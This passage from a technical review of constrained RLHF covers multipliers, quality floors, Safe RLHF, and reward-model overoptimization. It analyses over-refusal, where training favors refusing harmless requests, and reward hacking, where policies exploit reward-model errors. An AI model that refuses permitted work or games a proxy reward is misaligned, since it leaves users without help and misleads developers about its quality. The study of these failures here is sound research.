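One of those comparisons replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight ν, so that each response scored R − νC. The researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results inferior to those of Safe RLHF. With a KL penalty, some fixed weight should in principle lead to the same policy as the constraint. The fixed weights may have done worse because the best one lies between 2 and 5, a range the researchers didn't test, or because changing the weight during training helps the model learn. The experiment shows that the multiplier spared the researchers a search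 for the weight, but a fixed weight might still have matched it.

Ji and colleagues tested the cost model in a similar way, replacing it with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, and using the highest probability as the cost. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Safe RLHF won 85.6% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.6% on harmlessness, while the classifier version won 74.0% and 64.5%. Training on a single combined ranking gave 65.1% and 68.6%. The rankings within the cost model therefore seem to provide useful information beyond the safety labels.

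### Refusals and the missing floor on helpfulness

Safe RLHF sets no floor on helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request could satisfy the cost constraint if the cost model scored refusals low enough. The objective, the KL penalty and the instruction-following examples discourage this, but none rules it out.

Training can favor a refusal even when the helpful answer is safe. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program. A useful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, while a polite refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −6. Ignoring the division by 1 + λ, which doesn't change the ranking, the answer scores 3 + 2λ and the refusal scores −1 + 6λ. Training therefore favors the refusal when λ is above 1. Both responses count as safe because their costs are below zero, but a lower cost still raises the score. With a threshold of −3 on the average cost, the harmless answer even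 counts toward a violation. If the average cost over all prompts falls well below −3, λ will drop and training will favor the answer again. But most of those prompts are about safety, so the average is a poor measure of how the model treats ordinary users.

These numbers are invented, and whether real cost models score harmless answers this way needs to be tested. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the Safe RLHF cost model often reacted to sensitive words, gave harmless responses inflated costs and misclassified most of the benign prompts in a test. Such errors would make refusing more attractive in this kind of case. The paper proposes a rival cost model, so independent confirmation would be useful.

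Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful, and they say they want a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". Their instructions to raters partly address this problem by treating a bare refusal as safe but ranking an answer with advice, facts or legal guidance as safer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a follow-up for models that also process images, tells raters to give a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a meaningful next step. Such rules encourage better refusals, but they don't necessarily encourage the model to answer harmless requests that it could have answered.

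Dai and colleagues report only a handful of examples of refusals. In one, a red-team prompt asks for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 lists some, which the researchers count as a successful attack, while Beaver-v3 refuses and argues against the idea. Many people would prefer the refusal, but a teacher preparing a classroom debate might have good reason to want the list. Ji and colleagues also noticed that models trained with ordinary PPO on an older dataset often declined to respond or gave too little detail, but they did not quantify this.

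Neither paper reports how often the Safe RLHF models refused harmless requests. The evaluation set consisted of prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from open datasets and a tenth of the red-team prompts, with no separate results for ordinary requests. The higher helpfulness scores are evidence that the models didn't collapse into curt refusals, but the models could still have become less helpful on harmless requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a loss during one reinforcement learning stage, when refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%.

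Adding a floor would take a second constraint with its own multiplier. This constraint could require mean helpfulness on harmless prompts to stay close to the starting model's. Dai and colleagues could have measured this on the about 1,450 to 1,500 prompts unrelated to safety that they already had in each round. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) takes a related approach with BeaverTails data. It keeps helpfulness as the objective and requires the probability of refusal to be high on unsafe prompts and low on every safe prompt.

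## Adjusting the multiplier during training

In the running example, a floor of 0.85 on mean quality needs a multiplier of about 13.7, but developers training a real model don't know that number in advance. They can let the training run search for it by updating the multiplier after each batch of rollouts:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\tau - \hat q)\big)$$

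Here τ is the threshold, q̂ is the mean quality of the latest rollouts, and η is a step size. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier from going negative, because a negative multiplier would reward bad answers. Safe RLHF uses a version of this rule that updates the logarithm of λ.

### How quality overshoots the floor

As before, a full answer has a quality of 1.0 and takes 800 tokens, a stub has a quality of 0.4 and takes 200, and β is 2. Suppose a run with a floor of 0.70 has settled with λ at 10 and the policy giving full answers half the time. The developers then raise the floor to 0.85 and use a step size of 40. Each round measures quality, updates λ and then adjusts the policy. One round is too short for the policy to catch up with the new λ, so in this example it closes a quarter of the gap between its current log-odds of a full answer and the best log-odds for that λ.

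The initial shortfall of 0.15 adds 40 × 0.15 = 6 to the multiplier. The share of full answers then rises from 50% to 61%, and quality reaches 0.77. The remaining shortfall of 0.08 adds another 3.3 to the multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Mean quality after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 0.89 |
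| 8 | 10.8 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 0.82 |
| 13 | 15.0 | 0.86 |

After round 2, λ is well above 13.7, but quality is still just short of the floor, so λ rises again. Quality then passes the floor and climbs to 0.91 even though λ has started to fall, because λ is still too high. By the time quality is back at the floor, λ has dropped too far, and quality falls to 0.82. Mean length swings between about 620 and 710 tokens. The swings shrink, and quality eventually settles at 0.85.

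A smaller step size makes the swings smaller but slows the search. With a step size of 4, quality would overshoot by less than 0.01 but would take 15 rounds to reach the floor instead of 3.

### What goes wrong and how it looks in the logs

Oscillation shows up as regular waves in both curves, with the multiplier peaking shortly before quality does. If the waves are shrinking, developers can wait or reduce the step size, but waiting won't help if they are growing. Stopping such a run at an arbitrary point is also risky. In the example, quality averages 0.86 over rounds 3 to 13, which meets the floor, but the model from round 10 scores 0.82.

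Noise in the quality estimate makes the multiplier move irregularly. When three-quarters of the answers are full, the mean quality of 64 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.03. With a step size of 40, the multiplier would typically move by about 1.3 per round even if true quality were exactly at the floor. Developers can identify noise as the cause if quality stays steady on a larger, separate sample while the multiplier jitters. Averaging over several batches steadies the multiplier but adds to the lag, because the older rollouts come from earlier versions of the policy.

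An unreachable floor gives the clearest pattern, with quality flat below the floor and the multiplier rising in a straight line. Suppose the floor is 0.90 and the model can't do better than 0.80. Each update then adds 4 to the multiplier, which rises by 400 in 100 rounds. At a multiplier of 400, a gain of 0.01 in measured quality offsets 400 extra tokens, so the model has almost no pressure to be brief, and small errors in the quality score can have large effects. If the floor were then lowered to 0.75, the multiplier would fall by only 2 per round and take 200 rounds to come back down. A cap on the multiplier prevents such a long recovery. With a cap, the sign of trouble is a multiplier stuck at its cap while quality stays below the floor.

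A threshold can also be reachable but require a very large multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues tightened a limit on harm for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and computed the multiplier at each setting. When the limit on average cost went from −4.25 to −4.50, the multiplier rose from 1.7 to 17.4, while the actual average cost fell by only 0.14. At −5.00, no multiplier worked. In a training log, a multiplier heading for a high but finite value would rise more and more slowly as quality approached the floor.

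Quality may also stay below a floor that the model could reach. The ideal problem, in which training can choose any policy, is well behaved because policies can be mixed. For example, choosing by coin flip between policies with qualities of 0.8 and 0.9 gives a policy with a quality of 0.85. Averaging the parameters of two networks, however, gives a network whose quality could be anything. Training can therefore get stuck at a poor solution, or the best policy may be one that the network can't represent. In the logs, this looks the same as an unreachable threshold. To tell them apart, developers can train a copy of the model for quality alone. If the copy clears the floor, the threshold is reachable and the problem lies in the combined training. If it doesn't, the threshold may still be reachable, because that run may also have got stuck.

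### Correcting for the lag

Much of the oscillation comes from reacting to old information, so a natural remedy is to predict where quality is heading. Li and colleagues do this with "optimistic primal-dual updates", where "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. Their implementation replaces the current shortfall in the update with twice the current shortfall minus the previous one. In round 3 of the example, the current shortfall is 0.007 and the previous one was 0.084. The ordinary rule raises the multiplier by 0.3, but the corrected rule lowers it by 2.8, because quality is rising fast and will soon pass the floor. If training used this correction from the start with the same step size of 40, quality would peak at 0.86 and stay within 0.01 of the floor from round 3 on.

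The paper shows that the ordinary rule can fail even in very simple problems. If the objective is linear in both the policy and the multiplier, simultaneous updates spiral away from the solution at any step size. A KL penalty damps this motion, which is why the swings in the table shrink, but the damping may be too weak. In a toy problem with one prompt, the more helpful of two answers was allowed at most 30% of the time. With a β of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic updates converged but the ordinary ones never did.

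Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B, the starting model in Safe RLHF, on about 27,000 prompts, maximising helpfulness within a harm limit. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive helpfulness, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. However, the researchers chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. Compared with the learning rates used for Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, the policy's was about five times as large and the multiplier's about twelve times. The experiment therefore shows that the correction helps when updates are too aggressive, but not that it improves on ordinary updates with well-chosen step sizes, which also require nothing extra.

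### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the interplay between policy and multiplier altogether. Because the best policy under a KL penalty is a known adjustment of the reference policy, developers can sample responses from the reference model, score them once, and calculate what mean quality would be under any λ. For a quality floor, the best multiplier is the one that minimises

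$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,(q(y) - \tau) - c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This function is convex in λ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Its slope is the adjusted policy's mean quality minus the threshold, so the mean quality equals the threshold when the slope is zero. In the running example, the minimum is at λ = 13.7. The developers then train the model once, with the weight fixed at that value.

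Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their constraint required average safety to exceed the reference model's by a margin, and they tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The predicted safety gains closely matched the gains after training, and the trained models nearly satisfied the constraints. A negative margin allows a loss of up to that amount. Many developers would want to state a quality floor this way, for example as at most two points below the starting model.

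The estimate was more sensitive to the number of responses per prompt than to the number of prompts. It stabilised at about 600 prompts, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a small sample contains few very good responses, so the calculation must weight them more heavily to reach the target. Concise but complete answers might pose the same problem. If the reference model gives one only once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 128 responses will contain none 88% of the time.

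In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) return to updating λ repeatedly. They train the policy for a fixed λ, measure how far the policy is from the constraint, update λ and train again. Because the policy catches up with λ before each measurement, there is much less lag. In the running example, quality would go from 0.70 to 0.91, then 0.84, then 0.85. The measurements also come from the trained network rather than from a calculation about an ideal policy, so they reflect anything the network failed to learn.

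The drawback is that each of those three steps takes a full round of training. Li and colleagues make this criticism and add that the inner training only approximates the best policy for each λ. Zhang and colleagues report successful experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpfulness and harm. A sensible compromise may be to start from the multiplier calculated in advance and repeat the training only if the model misses the floor.

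### Applying the multiplier without training

The same calculation can guide a model whose weights are frozen. In LARA, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, the model writes several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest combined score. For a harm limit, that score is helpfulness minus λ times harm. For a quality floor, it would be λ times quality minus cost.

The researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, which gave a value of 0.6 for the Llama model. They tested it on 1,024 other prompts, choosing the best of 20 responses to each. A λ of zero led to very harmful responses, while a λ of 2 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. With the calibrated value, the method gave the best trade-off of any that left the model frozen, though Safe RLHF did better. Automatic reward and cost models scored the responses in these comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini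 judged the responses instead, the three values of λ scored almost the same. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but the benefit of the calibrated value still appears with only one kind of evaluator.

With this approach, developers can change the threshold without retraining, which is useful if different customers need different floors. But choosing among 20 responses makes little sense if the goal is to save tokens, because in the running example the reference model would write about 10,000 tokens to produce one answer of 650. Chittepu and colleagues also apply the multiplier at each token as the model writes, which avoids generating all 20 responses. They describe that version as a heuristic, and in the automatic evaluation on the Llama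 model, all the token-level methods scored lower on helpfulness than the starting model.

### Training on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* adapts DPO to constraints. It first trains a model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons, and scores a response's helpfulness by the ratio of its probability under this model to its probability under the reference model. It then trains a second model on harm comparisons, using that score and a multiplier. The method trains two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF, and most experiments ran on a single GPU.

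The researchers kept λ fixed in their main version, at values from 1 to 4. An adaptive version started from the model trained at λ = 2 and ran for 20 more steps, with λ capped at 10. It used an existing cost model to measure harm, so it gave up part of the saving in memory. The paper reports these scores for four harm limits:

| Limit on cost | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
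| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

The trend is in the expected direction, but the size of the changes is suspicious. Loosening the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raised helpfulness by 5.7 points. Such a small change should make little difference in a problem with a KL penalty, so noise or the short training run may have affected the scores more than the limit did. Training and evaluation also used different cost models to measure harm, so the scores don't show whether the models met their limits.

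In the paper's own results, the model with a fixed λ of 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the adaptive version did worse on both scores at three of the four limits, including the 1.495 used in the main experiments. The paper says that adapting λ clearly improved on the λ = 2 model, but the λ = 3 results make the evidence for the adaptive multiplier weak. The case for this method therefore depends on its low memory use.

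### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty that applies only while average harm exceeds its limit. It proves that if rewards never exceed R_max in size and the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, the best possible policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. For a quality floor in the running example, where the largest cost is 8, the theorem would require a weight of 800 to keep the shortfall within 0.01. This is very conservative, since a weight of about 13.7 is enough. The theorem doesn't certify the models trained in the paper, because the researchers used a moderate weight and did not calculate R_max.

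Human evaluators preferred the method's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on labels of safe and unsafe responses. The preference could be due to the better measure of harm, the fixed penalty, or both.

### Which guarantees reach a real network

Most of the proofs concern an ideal policy that can take any form, and only some say anything about networks.

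| Method | What the theory guarantees | What is missing for a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic updates | The final ideal policy converges to the best one | Networks get only close to it, under further assumptions |
| Multiplier found before training | A near-optimal policy if the scores are accurate | Training may not reach that policy |
| Repeated training and updating | A near-optimal network, up to a "parametrization gap" | The gap depends on what the network can represent |
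| LARA | An accurate multiplier, given enough samples | Best-of-20 only approximates the ideal policy |
| Primal-dual DPO | Near-optimal results for a policy drawn at random from all rounds | Covers neither the last policy nor networks |
| Fixed penalty | A small violation at the best solution | Training may not find the best solution |

The tested versions also differ from those in the proofs. Li and colleagues, for instance, prove convergence for a method that predicts both the policy and the multiplier, but when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model, they corrected only the multiplier and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. The final model's quality still has to be measured, even with these proofs.

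Five of the six methods were tested with helpfulness as the objective and harm as the constraint, so none of those tests involved a floor on helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues state their method for constraints on any secondary score. The mathematics is the same for a harm limit and a quality floor, but feasibility can differ. A model can almost always meet a harm limit by refusing more often, but it has no comparably easy way to raise quality. A quality floor is therefore more likely to be infeasible, unless the starting model already exceeds it.

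### Choosing a method

If possible, developers should set the floor slightly below the starting model's measured quality, which guarantees that at least one policy meets it. They can then sample at least 100 responses to each of several hundred prompts and use them to calculate the multiplier. Next, they can train once with the multiplier fixed and measure quality on separate prompts. If the model misses the floor, they can adjust the multiplier and train again. This method needs a KL penalty and a reference model that already gives some good answers.

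Updating the multiplier during training makes more sense when the prompts or the model's abilities will change a lot, because a value calculated at the start would soon be out of date. A small step size and a cap are sensible defaults, and the optimistic correction is worth adding if the multiplier still swings. A fixed penalty is simpler if the developers have a reliable upper bound on the multiplier. Primal-dual DPO suits teams that have comparisons but little memory. LARA suits teams that can't change the weights but have enough compute to generate several responses for each one they use.

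## Setting the threshold when the reward model is only a proxy

A multiplier can hold a reward model's score at whatever threshold the developers choose, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that as training raises the score, quality as people judge it improves for a while and then often declines. This problem, called overoptimization, limits how high developers can usefully set a quality floor.

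Suppose developers train a model only to raise its reward model score. They save a copy every 200 steps and ask people to rate each copy's responses from 0 to 10.

| Training step | Reward model score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 600 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 800 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

The rating peaks at a score of about 2.5, so that is the highest threshold worth considering. A threshold of 3.4 would push the model towards answers that people barely prefer to the original ones.

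### Why the score stops tracking quality

A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, and training then moves the policy towards responses unlike them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this shift in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as is common. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy, and they could then track both models' scores during policy training. The policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion.

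The researchers called a response unsupported if it contained a token that would almost never come next in the proxy's training data. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported responses. For unsupported ones, agreement was only 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, so increases in the proxy score became less reliable evidence of better quality.

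A better reward model delays overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* credits the gold-model method to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

Dai and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. After 79 steps of ordinary PPO, the model won 51% of comparisons with the starting model. After 158 steps it won 47%, although its reward model score had kept rising. The researchers call this a severe decline, but the later checkpoint still won 47% of its comparisons with the earlier one. Two checkpoints are also too few to show where quality peaked.

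### When the reward has several components

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at the "proxy point", the score at which true quality peaks and starts to fall. They studied composite rewards, which add up scores for different aspects of a response. Stopping training early works poorly with these because one component may pass its proxy point while another is still well short of its own. They instead use constraints to bring each component to its proxy point and hold it there.

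The right level for one component depends on the others. Suppose one reward model gives a score a for detail, another gives a score b for examples, and true quality is

$$12(a+b) - a^2 - b^2 - ab$$

The last term is included because both scores rise when the model adds text, so a high score on one makes raising the other less useful. If b stays at 0, quality peaks at 36 when a is 6, and the same holds with a and b swapped. Setting both scores to 6 also gives a quality of 36, so raising the second score from 0 to 6 adds nothing. Quality is highest, at 48, when both scores are 4.

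Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words and phrasing matched the line a person had written. The other was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the human line and three for text diversity.

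To find the proxy points, they ran PPO ten times without a KL penalty, optimizing only METEOR in five runs and only intent in the other five. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards and took its highest point. This point differed from the two separate peaks, and thresholds based on it led to better models. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

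The researchers then compared four ways of using these thresholds:

| Method | What training optimises | Constraint on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Exactly the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | At most the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Weighted squared distance from the proxy points, made as small as possible | None |

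The μ-PPO method uses ordinary quality floors, but its objective is closeness to the original model (low KL divergence) instead of brevity.

### Why a multiplier can become negative

An ordinary floor's multiplier never goes below zero. In ξ-PPO, the score has to equal the threshold θ, so the multiplier ξ follows the same update rule without that limit:

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\theta - \hat v)$$

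where v̂ is the average score of recent rollouts. Suppose θ is 2.5, ξ is 0.1, η is 0.5 and the average score is 2.9. The update subtracts 0.2, so ξ becomes −0.1. Training now rewards the model for lowering its score, and continues to do so until the score has come back down.

An equality constraint is a floor and a ceiling at the same level. If each had its own nonnegative multiplier, ξ would be the floor's multiplier minus the ceiling's. ξ is positive when the floor is pushing the score up and negative when the ceiling is pushing it down.

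A ceiling on quality makes sense only because the reward model is imperfect. It can help when something else pushes the score past its useful range. In the experiments, μ-PPO reached or exceeded both thresholds and kept increasing the intent score beyond its proxy point, possibly because raising METEOR also raised intent. An ordinary floor can't correct for that. A ceiling is less likely to matter with a single floor and pressure to shorten responses, because shortening usually lowers the score to the threshold.

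A negative multiplier also has a drawback, because it penalises all high scores in the same way, whether they come from usefulness or from exploiting an error in the reward model.

### How well the constraints worked

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the two methods that stayed close to the original model, reached higher evaluation scores than the others, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead by the end of training. All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective pushed the rewards up while its constraints held them down, which made its multipliers oscillate. The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair because ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten tuning runs, as many as the researchers used to find the proxy points.

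Moskovitz and colleagues also raised and lowered the ξ-PPO thresholds by 10%. With lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher thresholds, training no longer kept the model close to the original and pushed the rewards beyond their useful range, which also lowered the evaluation score. In runs three times as long as usual, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO, but one of its three long runs became unstable at about twice the usual length, and that run's METEOR and evaluation scores both fell.

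Finding the thresholds with ten separate runs takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried to find them during a single run of 256,000 steps, twice the usual length. They used Nelder–Mead, a hill-climbing method that keeps a small set of candidate points and replaces the worst one. With two rewards, the set contains three pairs of thresholds. They trained the model to reach each pair, measured its evaluation score there, and then moved to a new pair in a more promising direction. It helped to start near the original model's scores, because random pairs were often impossible to reach, and to limit each pair to an eighth of the training steps.

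The search performed well with a fraction of the total compute, though it sometimes stopped at a local maximum. With BLEU added as a third reward, it also beat tuned PPO in a third as many training steps. But BLEU was already one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so adding it as a reward may have raised that score directly.

These results show that constraints can hold a proxy near a chosen value and that the choice matters. They are little evidence about human preferences, because the researchers picked evaluation metrics for which both rewards would show overoptimization and state that they weren't trying to model what people prefer. The sample outputs show the gap between the metrics and human preferences. In one conversation, a patient describes a sore throat, the other speaker says an examination is needed, and the model has to write the patient's reply. "Do you have any fever?"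 scored 0.70, while "I don't feel good" scored 0.66. One of the diversity metrics was also based on maximum length, so the same evaluation would be a poor choice for a model trained to be brief.

### A floor stops pushing, but an objective doesn't

Human ratings in the table peak at a reward model score of 2.5, but developers who maximise the score will push past that point because nothing in the objective marks it. A KL penalty slows the increase and eventually stops it, but quality may already have fallen by then. If the developers instead minimise length with a floor of 2.1 on the score, the objective doesn't reward scores above the floor.

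A constraint stops rewarding a higher score once the threshold is met, which is a good reason to put an unreliable measure in the constraint and an exact one, such as token count, in the objective. A model can lower its token count only by writing fewer tokens. Safe RLHF used the learned helpfulness score as the objective, so training kept rewarding higher scores with no threshold at which to stop.

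But a floor limits how far training pushes the score without constraining how the model reaches it. Suppose one response takes 600 tokens and another takes 150, and both score 2.1. People rate the long one 7.3 and the short one 5.0, but the reward model scores them equally because it gives a confident tone as much credit as a complete answer. Both meet the floor, and length pressure favors the short one. A score of 2.1 may therefore correspond to a different human rating under length pressure than it did in the run that produced the table.

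A later test of ξ-PPO gives some support to this worry. Dai and colleagues used it as a baseline with one learned reward model instead of the two simple rewards. To set the threshold, they trained PPO several times without a KL penalty, compared each run's proxy score with the gold score, and chose the most conservative peak. The constraint kept the proxy score close to the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

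In theory, only one policy reaches a given average score with the smallest possible KL divergence, so the continued change in the gold score suggests that training hadn't converged to that policy. The response lengths also suggest this, since they varied more unpredictably under ξ-PPO than under any other method compared.

Part of the instability could come from a change Dai and colleagues made to the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues had passed ξ through the tanh function, a smooth curve that keeps the resulting weight between −1 and 1. The curve flattens near its ends, which slows the updates. At ξ = 2, the weight is 0.96, and an update moves ξ only about 7% as far as it would at zero. Dai and colleagues used large batches and few training steps, so the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model had met the constraint. They replaced tanh with clipping at −1 and 1, which lets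 the multiplier react faster but may also have made it overshoot more. They didn't report a comparison of the two versions.

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) achieved the highest gold scores with all three sizes of proxy. It trains the reward model to predict which tokens are likely in its own training data, and gives a very low value to any token whose predicted probability is below about 1 in 10,000. This keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can judge. BSPO also continued to improve at KL distances where a plain KL penalty no longer prevented overoptimization. BSPO's designers ran the comparison themselves, and it doesn't include length pressure. It still suggests that developers can gain more by better defining the range of responses than by choosing the threshold more carefully.

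### New reward models need new thresholds

Developers can also collect comparisons on the trained model's latest responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) followed this process over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and preferences from a gold model with 7 billion. Overoptimization weakened from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every design they tested. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds.

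Retraining the reward model makes a threshold safer, but it doesn't remove the need for one. It also makes the old threshold obsolete. The scores have no fixed zero, so a score of 2.1 may be excellent on the old scale and mediocre on the new one. Even if the developers align the two scales, the peak may have moved.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results from combining the comparisons from all rounds. Starting each round from the original model was also robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. So if a model has overshot the peak, developers may do better to return to an earlier version than to lower the threshold and continue training. The experiments used small models and simulated preferences, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a large model with human raters.

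Another option is to use several reward models and apply the floor to the lowest of their scores. Suppose three models give a response 2.9, 2.6 and 1.1. The average is 2.2, which would pass a floor of 2.1, but the lowest score would not. This protects against an error in one model, but not against an error that all of them share. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the four models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds, and most runs with ensembles still showed overoptimization. Training the models on different data would probably make shared errors less common. Because the lowest score is always at or below the average, developers need to find the lowest score's peak separately.

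### Choosing the threshold

Developers should start by measuring the reference model with both the reward model and a better measure, such as human ratings, especially if they plan to set the floor relative to that model. A model that has already been through RLHF may be past the peak in quality. If the reference model were the 1,000-step copy in the table, a rule that the score may fall by at most 0.1 would set the floor at 3.3. That floor would prevent the model from returning to the answers that people rated 7.4.

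Developers can then find the peak by training a copy to raise the score alone, saving versions during training and evaluating each one with the better measure. A few evaluations may be enough, since Moskovitz and colleagues found that their surface kept its basic shape when they cut the number per run from 20 to 5. The peak can move between runs, so it is better to do several. A sharp rise in unsupported tokens is a useful warning sign, since it accompanied overoptimization in experiments by Dai and colleagues. If the reward has several components, developers have to find their peaks together.

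The threshold should then be somewhat below the peak. In the table, moving the score from 2.5 down to 2.1 lowers the rating by 0.1 points, while moving it up to 2.9 lowers the rating by 0.3. If the developers need a rating of at least 7.0, linear interpolation between the 200-step and 400-step copies gives a lowest acceptable score of 1.8. A threshold of 2.1 leaves a margin above 1.8 and below the peak at 2.5, which helps because the model will settle at the threshold and may score slightly lower on new prompts.

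The developers also have to check that the model can reach this level. Here it can, because the trial run passed 2.1 on its way up. With several thresholds, one model has to reach all of them at once, and separate trial runs can't show whether it can.

Finally, they should train briefly under length pressure and collect new ratings. If a score of 2.1 now goes with a rating of 6.5 instead of 7.3, the reward model is overrating the new, shorter answers. It is better to collect comparisons that include these answers, retrain the reward model and find the peak again than to raise the threshold, which might only produce more of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends testing the finished system with human judgments not used in training.

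## Average floors and per-prompt floors

Developers who set a quality threshold of 0.80 must also decide whether it applies to the average across prompts or to each prompt. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, with a quality of 0.88 on 90 of them and 0.10 on the other ten. Mean quality is 0.802, so the model passes an average floor of 0.80, although one prompt in ten gets a nearly worthless answer. This effect is called compensation, because good results on most prompts offset bad results on the rest.

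### Five versions of a floor

Let q(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x, and let q̄(x) be the mean quality of the model's responses to x. Developers can write a floor in at least five ways.

| Version | Constraint | What it promises a user |
|---|---|---|
| Average floor | $\mathbb{E}_x[\bar q(x)] \ge \tau$ | Answers are good enough on average across all users |
| Group floor | $\mathbb{E}_x[\bar q(x) \mid x \in G_k] \ge \tau$ for each group $k$ | Answers to this kind of question are good enough on average |
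| Per-prompt floor | $\bar q(x) \ge \tau$ for every $x$ | Answers to this exact question are good enough on average |
| Per-response constraint | $q(x,y) \ge \tau$ for every $x$ and every possible $y$ | This answer is good enough |
| Tail limit | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(u)\,du \ge \tau$ | Even the worst answers are good enough on average |

Here G_k is a group of prompts, such as all those in one language, and Q(u) is the quality that a share u of all responses fall below. The tail limit applies to the average quality of the worst share α of responses. At α = 1 it is the same as an average floor, and as α shrinks it approaches a per-response constraint.

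The model with 100 prompts fails a per-prompt floor of 0.80. It also fails a tail limit with α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of its responses average 0.10. Whether it passes a group floor depends on how the developers group the prompts. If the ten bad prompts are the only ones in Portuguese, the model fails the floor for that language. If the prompts are grouped into ten topics with one bad prompt in each, every group averages 0.802 and passes.

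Even with a per-prompt floor, the quality of any single response still depends on chance. In the running example, the policy that gives a stub a quarter of the time would meet a per-prompt floor of 0.85.

### Why an average floor leads to compensation

An average floor has one multiplier, so training gives quality the same weight on every prompt. Quality then ends up lowest on the prompts where it requires the most tokens.

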